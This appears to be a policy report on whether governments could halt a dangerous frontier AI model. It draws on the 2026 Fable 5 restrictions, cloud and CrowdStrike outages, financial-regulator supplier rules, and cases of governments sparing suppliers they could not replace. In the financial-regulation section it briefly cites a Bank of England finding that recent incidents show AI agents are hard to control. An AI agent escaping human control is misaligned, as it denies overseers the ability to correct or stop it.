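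Keir Starmer, then prime minister, and his officials spent several days lobbying the White House for a British exemption, but a source told the Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of special treatment. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that officials had indicated any relaxation would probably apply to everyone. The order was relaxed for everyone on June 30. Britain's closeness to Washington seems not to have helped it, though the order had not been aimed at Britain.

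The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reported that British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers had built Fable 5 into their work and lost it without warning. It named none of them, and the model was only three days old, so few can have come to depend on it. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was more worried about defense, because the most capable models now help to run drones and protect networks.

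The European Union also had to ask Washington for help. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had lost access to the models along with everyone else, and The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) described talks between Brussels and the White House about restoring it. ENISA would help European governments judge whether a model threatened their networks, but it was waiting for another government's permission to use the models.

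At the G7 summit in France on June 15 to 17, leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) reported that the partners could be countries or companies, and that the aim was partly to strengthen their cyber defenses against rivals such as China. French President Emmanuel Macron expected progress within weeks, according to Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. Such a scheme could protect an ally from an order meant for someone else, but the government that granted access could still withdraw it.

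Almost all of these governments complained about losing access, but hardly any asked for a say in whether a dangerous model should be stopped. Macron came closest, telling the summit it was a "good thing" that US officials recognized the danger of frontier models, although he called their response "strictly nationalist", Newsday reported. The complaints are understandable, since the evidence against Fable 5 was thin and nobody had shown it to the allies. Still, they suggest that other governments would also object strongly to an American halt made for good safety reasons, unless Washington explained those reasons quickly.

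### What would a cutoff cost Britain?

In August the Financial Times reported that the Cabinet Office, which coordinates British government policy, had asked the business department for an urgent study of what Britain would lose without frontier models. The National Security Secretariat was worried that a future restriction might last longer than the one in June. *A Preview of Everyone's Problem* (2026), a summary by Lumenova AI, which sells AI risk software, describes the two parts of the study.

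One part covers what British firms lose if they have to wait even a few weeks for a new model that competitors abroad are already using. The other covers whether foreign users of the newest models could find and exploit flaws in British systems before anyone fixes them. Officials expected to finish within weeks, but the government does not appear to have published any results.

A firm that has to wait for a new model can keep working with the old one, though it falls behind. A hospital or ministry that loses every model it uses has a different and probably much larger problem, so a study of delayed models would be of little use to ministers preparing for that loss. If the review does produce figures on the effects of losing particular services, though, ministers could use them to plan a halt of their own, because those effects are the same whoever switches the service off.

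A British halt could leave the country less safe if attackers abroad kept using a model that British defenders had given up. Ministers would therefore have a good reason to refuse to act alone, even if British public services could manage well without AI.

Britain also depends on the United States for information about the danger. Its AI Security Institute tests new models before release. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US systems had been confirmed secure, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Butcher (2026) reported in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos 5.1 model.

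The administration dropped the request after lobbying by Narayan, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (October 12, 2026). The interruption lasted only a few weeks, and there is no sign that it caused the institute to miss a dangerous model. But a government that cannot examine a model has to decide whether to order a halt based on whatever the provider and the provider's home government choose to tell it.

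None of this has made Britain use less foreign AI. According to Butcher, the government plans to use frontier models to defend its departments against cyberattacks. That may well be the right choice while attackers use these models too, but it also adds a use of AI that officials would find very hard to give up in an emergency.

### What sovereign AI has delivered

Sovereign AI programs try to give a state models, data centers or chips that no foreign government can take away. The June order made them more popular across the political spectrum. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) lists supporters from Gabriel Attal, the presidential candidate of Macron's party, to the far-right politicians Jordan Bardella and Geert Wilders. By late 2026 the programs had attracted considerable funding and produced some computing power and a few usable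 models, but no European or Canadian substitute for the best American models.

Britain has no frontier model of its own. The government has set up a £500 million fund for domestic developers, and SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan* puts the whole plan at £1.1 billion. Amazon alone has invested several times that amount in Anthropic. In October, AI minister Narayan was still hearing warnings that Britain could end up as a "high-value AI customer" (Koopman, 2026, *AI minister warned UK risks becoming 'high-value AI customer'*).

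The plan is also hard to judge against its goals. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the UK government has refused, on national security grounds, to list the capabilities it considers sovereign. A parliamentary committee warned in July that British scientists could lose key technologies "at a whim" and called for an overall plan, according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026).

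A country can host data centers without controlling them. Researchers at Oxford told Parliament in July that Britain hosts about 4 percent of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1 percent. Foreign cloud companies own most of the rest of the capacity in Britain and manage it through their own software, known as a control plane. If those companies or their governments restricted access, the servers "could become unusable", Amro Awad said in Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026).

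Proposed EU laws would triple the bloc's data center capacity within five to seven years and seek €120 billion of investment in chips by 2035. DigiconAsia reported that negotiations would take 18 to 24 months, so the laws are unlikely to pass before the end of 2027. The German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* observes that Europe is trying to reduce its reliance on the United States with methods once meant for reducing its reliance on China.

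Switzerland has gone furthest in developing an AI model as a public project. Two universities and the national supercomputing center released Apertus in September 2025 and let anyone download it, so nobody can withdraw it from a Swiss ministry that keeps a copy. But Apertus was well behind the most capable models at release, and they trained it on chips from Nvidia, an American company.

Losing access to foreign chips affects a country more slowly than losing access to foreign services. A government that owns its servers can keep using its existing chips after an export ban, but will have difficulty when it needs to replace them or train a larger model. Even allies are not guaranteed a supply. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published rules that sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips, and okhodjaev recounts that Portugal and Austria were in the middle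 tier. The Trump administration rescinded the rules that May.

The cheapest way to become less dependent on a provider is to run someone else's open-weight model. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* notes that the best Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does, although they are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon. okhodjaev calls using such a model a partial hedge. It gives the buyer a fallback and a better negotiating position, but the buyer still depends on the developer for updates and cannot independently determine what the model was trained to do. For a bank worried about US sanctions, using Chinese technology may itself be a legal risk.

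A state that runs its own copy of a provider's model can keep using it if the provider cuts off access. But if the model is dangerous, the state can't stop it from running elsewhere, because it can turn off only its own servers.

### Would a government halt a model it owns?

A government that owned the model it relied on could halt it without having to persuade a foreign company. Its own engineers could examine the model, and ministers could restart it whenever they liked. They would be less afraid to order a halt if nobody else could prevent them from ending it.

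A government that owns a model has spent public money on it and defended it to voters as a guarantee of independence. It would be investigating its own project, and switching it off would look like an admission of failure.

There is some evidence that governments are lenient with themselves. In *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared public and private operators under two US environmental laws. Public operators broke air pollution and drinking water rules more often than private ones, and regulators were less likely to penalize them for violations. These were mostly routine violations by local bodies, not national emergencies, but the conflict of interest is similar.

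Even a state-owned company can accept a very expensive halt, as the French electricity company EDF did in 2022. The state owned about 84 percent of EDF when it kept about a dozen nuclear reactors shut to check their pipes for cracks and make repairs. Europe was in an energy crisis, and France, which normally gets most of its electricity from reactors, became a net importer of electricity that year for the first time in decades. However, France had an independent nuclear regulator and could buy power from its neighbors, while a government with a national AI model might have neither an equivalent regulator nor a substitute for the model.

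Owning a model probably makes a government less willing to halt it, unless someone outside the project has the power to order a halt. It should also make the government more willing to halt a foreign model, since its services could switch to the domestic one. This would help Britain or Canada if the danger came from a single American provider, but not if all frontier models shared it.

Successful sovereign programs would also make a worldwide halt harder to arrange. The Oxford researchers want Britain to build frontier AI with countries such as Canada, France, Japan and South Korea, in a consortium based on Airbus or the physics laboratory CERN. The American government could not stop the consortium's model by sending a letter, because the members would have to agree to stop it. If their founding treaty required unanimity, a single government that depended on the model could keep it running.

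## What cloud outages and financial regulators show about concentrated suppliers

When a large cloud or security company has an outage, thousands of organizations lose the same supplier on the same day, and analysts later estimate their losses. These outages are the closest comparison to an AI halt for which such estimates exist. They add to the evidence from the Pentagon's removal of Claude, which gave an estimate of how long substitution takes but almost no information about daily losses. Outages reveal little about substitution time because they usually end before customers can replace the supplier.

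Cloud outages are also accidents, so they can't show whether a government would choose to bear such losses. Financial regulation provides closer evidence, because regulators already require banks to plan for the loss of an important supplier, and in the European Union they can order banks to stop using one.

### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, had a failure in its Northern Virginia data centers that began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on October 19, 2025, and lasted about 14 and a half hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to an unlucky coincidence between two copies of the same program.

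The program maintains the entries for DynamoDB, an Amazon database service, in the directory that computers use to find one another on the internet. One copy of the program had fallen behind and overwrote a new entry with an old one. The other copy was clearing out old entries and deleted the one just restored. The directory then listed no address for the database, and the program could not repair the entry by itself.

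Many other Amazon services use DynamoDB, so they failed too. One was EC2, which rents out servers and relies on the database to keep track of the physical machines. Engineers restored the directory after 2 hours and 37 minutes, but by then EC2 had lost track of so many machines that its attempts to register them again timed out. AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this, and customers could not start new servers normally for another 11 hours.

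Servers already running stayed up, and customers with copies of their databases in other regions could use those. But some backups also depended on Virginia. For about an hour and a half, many users of Redshift, a data analysis service, could not run queries anywhere in the world because a defect made the software check their credentials in Virginia. AWS's customer support site switched to another region as planned, but then locked out legitimate customers because a different system sent it bad data.

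The outage began in the middle of the night for most Americans but at 7:48 a.m. in Britain. Parallel Parliament's *Amazon Web Services* (2025) reproduces a minister's answer that it affected the Home Office, the vehicle licensing agency, the benefits department and the tax authority, HMRC. Taxpayers who tried to log in to file a return from about 9:30 a.m. got an error message, according to Scott (2025), in *What does the AWS outage mean for Making Tax Digital?*

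Nine days later the minister said the cost was still unknown, and the government does not appear to have published a figure since. The cost was probably small, because someone who can't file a tax return on Monday can usually file it on Tuesday. A halt that lasted past a filing deadline would be harder to manage, especially because HMRC is moving businesses to digital records. Scott noted that firms would soon have no offline alternative.

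Four government departments depended on the same cloud company, possibly without anyone having decided that they should. The day after the outage, the minister Lord Leong explained in the House of Lords that departments choose their suppliers independently (Parallel Parliament (2025)). Each department can make a sensible choice and the government can still end up with a dependence that no official approved.

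On October 29, an outage at Microsoft's cloud, Azure, disrupted several departments' online services for some hours, according to Parallel Parliament's *Microsoft* (2025). PublicTechnology reported that it also affected Heathrow Airport and the bank NatWest. A department that can run the same service on either Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud could have kept it running through both outages. A department that keeps its website with Amazon and its staff accounts with Microsoft may have been disrupted twice, even though it also has two suppliers.

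### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Microsoft Windows. On July 19, 2024, it sent out a faulty update that crashed millions of computers worldwide and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals (Reuters, *Fortune 500 firms to see $5.4 billion in CrowdStrike losses*, 2024).

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. But many of the crashed computers could not stay on long enough to download the fix, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. It took until July 24 for more than 97 percent of the affected Windows systems to come back online, according to ITPro's *Millions of devices bricked and $5.4 billion in losses*.

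The crash interrupted emergency call systems in several US states. In England, it took down the appointment and patient-record software that most family doctors use. NHS England said practices had long-standing arrangements for such failures and could use paper records and handwritten prescriptions. Those arrangements closely resemble a fallback that doesn't depend on AI, and doctors could use them because they still knew how to work on paper.

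The CrowdStrike outage affected every airline in the Fortune 500, but they recovered at different speeds. Delta canceled about 7,000 flights and estimated that it might owe customers $380 million, according to ABC News' *CrowdStrike estimates the tech meltdown caused by its bungling*. Its main American competitors were back to normal days earlier. Delta blamed CrowdStrike, which replied that the airline was using the outage to excuse its own mistakes. Whoever is right, recovery times varied so much within one industry that an average substitution time for "airlines" or "hospitals" would hide the organizations that most need help.

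Software companies did comparatively well in the CrowdStrike outage. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) attributes this to their use of the Linux operating system, rather than Windows, on most of their cloud servers. The protection was an unintended effect of that choice. Companies running Windows with a competitor's security software would also have avoided the outage that day, but a flaw in Windows itself would have affected them too.

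Amazon could repair its own data centers after its outage, whereas CrowdStrike's customers had to go to their own machines to fix them. Restarting a halted AI model that runs on its provider's servers would be like Amazon's repair. When the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Fable 5 on June 30, the public had the model back the next day. If an order covered copies that agencies run themselves, each agency would have to switch its copies off and later restart them.

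### What the loss estimates measure

Parametrix's *AWS us-east-1 Outage* (2025) estimates that the Amazon outage cost US companies $500 million to $650 million. Parametrix, which sells insurance against outages, tracks the availability of more than 7,000 online services and saw disruption at about 30 percent of them. It used its own model to estimate the financial losses from the disruption. CyberCube, which supplies risk software to insurers, estimated only how much insurance might pay, not total losses, and put the number of affected organizations at nearly 70,000.

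| Outage | Source | What the estimate covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2025 | Parametrix | US companies' losses | $500m to $650m |
| Amazon, 2025 | CyberCube | Insured losses | $38m to $581m |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Parametrix | Direct losses of Fortune 500 companies, except Microsoft | $5.4bn |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Parametrix | Insured part of those losses | $540m to $1.08bn |

None of these figures includes the cost to governments. The CrowdStrike estimate also leaves out smaller companies and losses that spread from one company to its customers. Both firms have an interest in how serious outages look, since Parametrix sells protection against them and CyberCube's clients pay for them. CyberCube expected the true figure to fall near the bottom of its range.

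Cruder estimates are much less reliable. The Express Tribune's *AWS outage leads to estimated losses of $75 million per hour* quoted a design agency's figure of $72.8 million an hour for Amazon alone. Nine hours at that rate would exceed Parametrix's highest estimate for all US companies combined. The agency may have counted all of Amazon's usual revenue as lost, although customers who can't order during an outage often order later.

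Parametrix divides the Amazon outage into two phases that together lasted about ten hours, so by its estimate US companies lost roughly $50 million to $65 million an hour. A 14-day outage would cost $17 billion to $22 billion, but only if losses continued at the same hourly rate.

That figure would be a poor guide even to a long cloud outage. It's too high if customers find other ways to work after a day or two, and too low if backlogs grow or customers leave for good. Parametrix also notes that the worst phase came at night in the United States, which reduced the damage. The hourly rate itself is wrong for AI, because AWS runs whole websites and payment systems, while many organizations could still do their main work without a frontier model.

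There is less data on outages of AI services. On June 10, 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT had a partial outage of more than ten hours after a routine update cut many of its servers off from the network. Nobody appears to have published a loss estimate for it comparable to those for the Amazon and CrowdStrike outages. It is also a little old to be a good guide, since agents now do work that chatbots did not do then.

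The distribution of the CrowdStrike losses is probably more useful than the total. The average affected company lost $44 million, but the average ranged from $6 million for manufacturers to $143 million for airlines, according to Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024). CRN's *CrowdStrike-Microsoft Outage To Cost $44M Per Fortune 500 Company* gives losses of $1.94 billion for health care and $1.15 billion for banking, together 57 percent of the $5.4 billion total. If the losses from an AI halt were as uneven, a government could avoid most of them by preparing fallbacks for a few kinds of work instead of keeping a manual version of everything.

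Recovery times were uneven too. Zywave (2025) quotes a Moody's analysis of more than 570 service providers that use AWS, in which 38 percent were running again within five hours, 59 percent within eight and 79 percent within twelve. A few took more than a day. Moody's cautioned that downtime does not necessarily mean lost revenue.

Customers absorbed most of these losses. Many cyber insurance policies pay nothing for the first 8 to 12 hours of an outage, according to Parametrix. Gorelick (2024) reported that the vast majority of the CrowdStrike damage would go uninsured. Contracts provide little more compensation, and small firms in particular can rarely negotiate better terms with a company like AWS, according to *AWS Outage Shows Vendor Dependency Risks* (Coyer and Alafriz, 2025).

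A government-ordered halt could leave customers in a similar position, partly because insurance policies often exclude losses from official orders. Customers would be angry at the government, rather than at the supplier as in an outage, and would ask for compensation or an exemption. Outage figures don't show how strong that pressure would be.

Unlike an accidental outage, a pause may come at a time the government can choose. If the danger allowed even a day's notice, users could finish urgent work, save their data and call in extra staff. The worst of the Amazon outage's long second phase came from systems that had stopped without warning and then all tried to recover at once.

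### Several models on a few clouds

AWS had roughly 30 percent of the world cloud market at the time of its outage, according to The Express Tribune. Industry estimates from the same period put Microsoft at about 20 percent and Google at about 13 percent. The British market is more concentrated. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority found in July 2025 that AWS and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 percent of customer spending on cloud infrastructure. Fewer than 1 percent of customers switched provider in a year. Some surely stayed because they were satisfied, but the regulator also blamed technical obstacles and the fees for moving data.

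The market for models is at least as concentrated. In December 2025, the investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic received 40 percent of businesses' spending on language models, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, and its figures are now a year old. There seem to be no comparable figures for governments, so nobody outside government can say how much public work would stop if one provider's service stopped.

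Market share is also an imperfect measure of dependence. A bank may spend much more on a model that drafts marketing emails than on one that screens payments for fraud, but losing the fraud model would hurt more. The fourth AI survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), published as the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), gives a better measure because it asks how important each use is. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports the survey's finding that 53 percent of high-materiality systems, the ones that matter most to a firm, used AI from an outside supplier. The survey covers all kinds of machine learning, so these suppliers don't necessarily make frontier models. The figure also doesn't show how many firms share the same supplier.

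European Central Bank research published on November 18, 2026, found that a common AI technology could expose institutions to the same risk even when they use it for different tasks, such as credit scoring and managing investments (EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026)). A supervisor who checks only the credit-scoring systems might see that several banks use different software and miss that all of it runs on the same model.

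Customers of different AI companies can also share a cloud supplier, since AWS now sells both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that on any given day each model has a 1 percent chance of failing and each cloud a 0.5 percent chance, all independently. An organization that uses one model on one cloud would then lose AI on about 1.5 percent of days.

| Arrangement | Chance of having no working model on a given day |
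|---|---|
| One model on one cloud | 1.5% |
| Two models on the same cloud | 0.51% |
| Two models on separate clouds | 0.02% |

Adding a second model on the same cloud removes about two-thirds of the risk, and putting it on a separate cloud removes nearly all of it. These figures assume that failures are more independent than they really are. For example, a fault in Virginia stopped Redshift users' work on other continents.

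Models from different developers may share weaknesses. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025), a brief from a Georgetown University research center, warns that the US industry could become a "digital monoculture" in which a few developers make nearly identical products with similar vulnerabilities and blind spots. It argues for policies that help smaller companies with different approaches enter the market. If the brief is right about the similarity, a dangerous flaw in one frontier model would be a good reason to suspect the others, and officials might have to halt several at once. More variety would reduce that risk, but a government would also have more companies to contact in an emergency.

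### How financial regulators treat suppliers that banks cannot lose

Financial regulators have long let banks choose their own suppliers and held the banks responsible for the consequences. That works badly when most banks choose the same supplier, because no single bank can fix the resulting risk to the system. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, warned that so many firms now share suppliers that "a single failure can reverberate across the financial system", as quoted in International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*.

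The European Union's answer is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. It sets rules for financial firms' use of technology and lets European regulators oversee the most important suppliers directly. In November 2025 they named 19 such suppliers, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM and Bloomberg, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*. One criterion is how hard a supplier would be to replace. The first list did not include Anthropic, OpenAI or any other specialist developer of AI models.

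Britain passed a similar law in 2023 but was slower to use it. On the day of the Amazon outage, which disrupted Lloyds Banking Group, Parliament's Treasury Committee asked the government why AWS was not yet covered (Vixio's *MPs Press UK Treasury On Delays To Critical Third Parties Regime*). Almost nine months later, the Treasury designated AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as the first "critical third parties", effective July 13, 2026. It added five more companies in November, including BlackRock and Bloomberg (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*), but none of the nine is a specialist AI developer.

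According to Thomas's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*, a designated company has to test how it would handle severe disruption, report incidents and assess itself against the rules, and regulators can commission outside experts to review it. They can also gather information and make rules for these companies. But the UK Government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* states that oversight covers only the systemic services a company provides to finance. Google's designation therefore does not automatically bring its Gemini models under the regime, even when a bank uses them through Google Cloud.

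The Treasury could designate AI companies. The Bank of England and the FCA told the Treasury Committee that certain AI providers could join the regime (*Artificial intelligence in financial services*). The committee has since called for major AI and cloud providers to be designated, according to Linklaters (2026). The government expects the total number of designations to stay small. A fair argument for waiting is that a bank that can still do its work without a model does not need the state to supervise the model's maker. But by the time an AI company clearly meets the standard for designation, banks may already have dismantled whatever they used before.

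Financial regulators have become more worried about AI in 2026. In June, the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system for the G20 governments, asked financial institutions to create safeguards against AI risks, according to PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Risk Catches Eye of Financial Stability Board* (2026). Its chair, Andrew Bailey, then wrote to G20 finance ministers on August 31. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, quotes Bailey's advice to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies". The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) adds that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control AI agents.

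These warnings mostly concern attacks that use AI and failures that spread through shared suppliers. A bank that prepared for the sudden loss of a shared supplier would also be better prepared for an official halt. But the Financial Stability Board can only make recommendations, and its members decide whether to put them into law.

### What an exit plan covers

An exit plan sets out how a firm would stop using a supplier without interrupting important services. DORA requires one for every technology service that supports a critical or important function. The firm has to identify alternatives, plan how to move its data and work to another supplier or back in-house, and test the plan.

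Before signing such a contract, the firm also has to assess concentration risk. It must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether the firm already depends on the same company, or a closely connected one, for other services. To check whether their backup arrangements work, firms test their continuity plans at least once a year, and the more important firms also undergo a simulated attack at least every three years.

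| Requirement | If one provider's model stops | If all frontier models stop |
|---|---|---|
| Exit plan | Useful if another model is approved and ready | Useless if the only alternative is another frontier model |
| Assessment of how easily the firm could replace the supplier | Shows where a switch would be slow | Misleading if it counts rival models as substitutes |
| Resilience test | Useful if the firm practices working without that model | Useful only if the firm practices working with none |

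The right-hand column describes a gap in how firms are likely to apply these rules, not a flaw in the rules. DORA lets a firm plan to bring work back in-house, which for some work could mean doing it without AI. But doing so costs more than naming a second vendor, and the act doesn't require a bank to consider losing every vendor.

Time is a bigger problem. Contracts for critical functions must include a transition period in which the old supplier keeps providing the service while the bank moves away. This is sensible if the supplier is raising its prices or closing a product line. It fails in a halt because the supplier is not allowed to continue, and Fable 5's customers had no transition period in June.

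British rules deal more directly with the sudden loss of a supplier. The Bank of England's supervisors expect exit plans to cover a "stressed exit", such as the supplier's collapse, as well as an orderly departure. Banks must also set a limit on disruption to each important service, often in hours or days, and show that they can stay within it in severe but plausible circumstances. If a bank's limit for payments is one day but replacing the AI system behind them takes two weeks, the bank has to fix that before anything goes wrong. A government could apply the same test to benefit payments or border checks, but it would have to accept the result even when fixing the problem is expensive.

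Britain requires designated critical suppliers to plan for the end of a systemic service, whatever the cause, and to help customers move to a replacement. These duties would be useful in a halt if the supplier could still hand over data and records while its models were off. However, they do not apply to Anthropic or OpenAI under the present designations.

All these rules were written for finance. A tax office that uses the same cloud as a bank does not answer to an equivalent outside regulator for its exit plan. John Hayes, an MP, asked HMRC and the benefits department how they would keep critical services running in a major internet outage. According to PublicTechnology, they replied that services are designed to stay up. Some presumably would, but people had just been unable to log in to HMRC's services.

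### When a regulator can order banks to stop

Under DORA, national supervisors can, as a last resort, require financial firms to suspend their use of a critical supplier's service, partly or completely, until the supplier has dealt with the risks regulators identified. They can also require firms to end the contract. UK regulators can bar a critical third party from serving financial firms if it breaks their rules.

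Neither power would currently be much use in an AI emergency. Both apply only to designated suppliers, so they could cover a frontier model only if a designated company sold it as part of a service under oversight. The European procedure is also slow, because regulators first send recommendations to the supplier, which has up to 60 days to reply. A supervisor who learned that a model was helping criminals empty bank accounts would need another law to stop it by the next day. A suspension would also apply only to financial firms, so hospitals and ministries could keep using the model.

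The European power still shows how dependence on a supplier can affect a decision to halt. Before ordering a suspension, supervisors must consider how serious the supplier's failings are and whether the suspension would endanger the continuity of a firm's business despite the firm's own efforts to avoid disruption.

It is reasonable for supervisors to consider whether a bank has a workable substitute before they suspend a service, since cutting a bank off from its payment system could do more harm than the fault that worried them. But a bank without a substitute then gives them a legitimate reason to hold back that they wouldn't have if it could manage without the supplier. Requiring banks to have an exit plan partly corrects for this, because supervisors can penalize a bank for not having one long before any emergency. If they enforce that requirement strictly, they will have fewer reasons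 to hesitate when they want to suspend a service.

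## Audit firms and SpaceX: whether governments spare suppliers they cannot replace

European bank supervisors must consider whether a bank could cope without a supplier before they suspend that supplier. Officials in other fields may hesitate for the same reason, even where no rule requires them to. The last step in the argument about dependence is the prediction that a government will delay action against a company it can't replace, grant it exceptions or leave it alone.

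Auditing and space launch have longer records than AI. In each, the US government considered acting against a company that few others could replace, and held back to some degree. Governments have also removed suppliers that they or their economies relied on, but this took years when the suppliers were hard to replace.

### The collapse of Arthur Andersen

US law requires public companies to have an outside auditor check their accounts. In 2001 five large firms did this for almost all of the biggest companies. One of them, Arthur Andersen, audited the energy company Enron, and Andersen staff shredded Enron documents as a federal investigation approached. The Justice Department charged the firm itself, and a jury convicted it of obstruction of justice in June 2002.

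Clients began leaving months before the verdict, and Andersen stopped auditing public companies at the end of August. In 2005 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the trial judge had given the jury faulty instructions. By then almost nothing remained of the firm, which had employed about 85,000 people worldwide, so the ruling could not restore it. The Commerce Department, by contrast, was able to restore Fable 5 after 18 days.

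Most of Andersen's clients found new auditors within months. Many of its partners joined rival firms and took their clients with them, so the people who knew each company's accounts often kept working on them. The lasting harm was to competition, which earlier mergers had already reduced. The four remaining firms audited more than 78 percent of US public companies, according to GAO's *Public Accounting Firms* (2003). Accounting Today reported that 88 percent of the companies GAO surveyed would not consider hiring any firm outside these four for an audit.

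A company can have little choice of auditor even with four firms in the market, because US rules bar auditors from doing certain consulting work for companies they audit. If one of the four audits a manufacturer and another designs its financial software, the manufacturer has only two candidates when it wants to change auditors. The collapse of either would leave one. In 2008, GAO found that 82 percent of the Fortune 1000 saw their choice as limited to three firms or fewer, and about 60 percent thought there was too little competition.

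GAO warned in a 2003 report that this scarcity might protect the remaining firms, which might come to believe they were "too few to fail". It advised the government to hold individual partners and employees accountable where appropriate, as Accounting Today recounted.

### Why prosecutors settled with KPMG

Two years later the Justice Department charged KPMG, one of the four, with conspiracy. KPMG admitted to a fraud that generated more than $11 billion in false tax losses for wealthy clients and earned the firm at least $115 million in fees. The department agreed to defer the prosecution and to drop the charge if the firm met certain conditions until the end of 2006.

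KPMG paid $456 million, about four times those fees, and accepted an outside monitor. It also agreed to close its tax business for rich individuals within six months, according to Accounting Today's *KPMG settles tax shelter case*. The firm complied, and a judge approved the dismissal of the charge in January 2007, the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. drops criminal case against KPMG*.

*Prepared Remarks of Attorney General Alberto R. Gonzales* (2005), delivered on the day of the settlement, is the best evidence of the government's reasons. Gonzales said the decision reflected the fact that convicting an organization can hurt innocent workers and "can even have an impact on the national economy". This is direct evidence that fear of wider damage mattered. But he did not mention Andersen or the number of audit firms, so it is only an inference that officials feared being left with three.

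Journalists and outside experts made that inference at the time. Weil (2005) wrote in *KPMG to Pay $456 Million In Settlement on Tax Shelters* that an indictment would have meant "almost certain death" for KPMG. The experts Accounting Today consulted expected a guilty verdict to bar the firm from working for public companies. Prosecutors must have known this, but that doesn't prove it determined their decision.

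KPMG also admitted wrongdoing in its tax practice, whereas Andersen had destroyed evidence about an audit and fought the charge. Under Justice Department guidelines, prosecutors had been expected since 1999 to consider harm to bystanders, so the same policy applied when they indicted Andersen. But by 2005 they had seen what an indictment could do to an audit firm. That experience and KPMG's cooperation probably both influenced them.

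Prosecutors also charged individuals, as GAO had advised. They first charged nine people, including six former KPMG partners, according to the IRS's *KPMG to Pay $456 Million for Criminal Violations* (2005). They later charged more, but in 2007 a judge dismissed the charges against 13 defendants because the government had pressed KPMG to stop paying their legal fees. Charging individuals instead of the firm protected the audit market but was not a very effective punishment.

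### Banks that seemed too important to convict

The evidence from banking is more explicit. In 2012 HSBC admitted to failures that had let drug cartels launder money, and it too received a deferred prosecution agreement. Attorney General Eric Holder told senators the following March that some banks had become so large that "it does become difficult for us to prosecute them". He later said people had misunderstood him and that no bank was above the law. In 2016, Republican staff of a House committee published internal documents showing that senior Justice Department officials had overruled a recommendation to prosecute HSBC. The staff attributed the decision to fear of harming the financial system. They had a political interest in that conclusion, but it fits Holder's original remark.

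Prosecutors then found a way to convict large banks without destroying them. Credit Suisse and BNP Paribas pleaded guilty in 2014, and regulators let them keep their licenses. New York's regulator suspended part of BNP's dollar business for a year, but gave the bank six months to prepare. That suspension resembles an AI pause that covers only the dangerous activity and allows time to arrange substitutes.

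Convictions may also be less likely to destroy companies than Andersen's collapse suggested. In *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (2013), Gabriel Markoff looked for publicly traded companies that had failed because of a conviction between 2001 and 2010 and found none. Prosecutors may have spared the companies most likely to fail, which would partly explain the result. Still, officials who remember Andersen may overestimate the harm of acting against a company.

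### The 2025 review of SpaceX's contracts

Elon Musk's company SpaceX launches most American satellites and carries NASA's astronauts. On June 5, 2025, during a public quarrel over a tax and spending bill, President Trump threatened to cancel the government's contracts with Musk's businesses. Musk replied that SpaceX would begin retiring its Dragon spacecraft "immediately". Musk withdrew his threat about five hours later, according to Scientific American's *The Trump-Musk Fight Could Have Huge Consequences for U.S. Space Programs*.

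SpaceX's Dragon was the only American spacecraft able to take astronauts to the International Space Station. Without it, NASA would have had to rely on Russia, according to the Associated Press article *Musk’s threat to decommission Dragon space capsule* (Fortune, 2025). NASA had tried to avoid this by also paying Boeing to develop a spacecraft, Starliner. But Starliner had so many faults on its first crewed flight in 2024 that NASA brought the two astronauts home on a Dragon.

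Musk's leverage had limits, because carrying out the threat would have meant giving up a NASA contract worth roughly $5 billion. His leverage also did not stop the government from examining his contracts. On June 9 an official at the General Services Administration asked the Defense Department, NASA and other agencies to list the value of each SpaceX contract and say whether a competitor could do the work. The Wall Street Journal first reported this, and Investing.com summarized its story in *Trump officials reviewed SpaceX contracts, found most too critical to cut* (2025).

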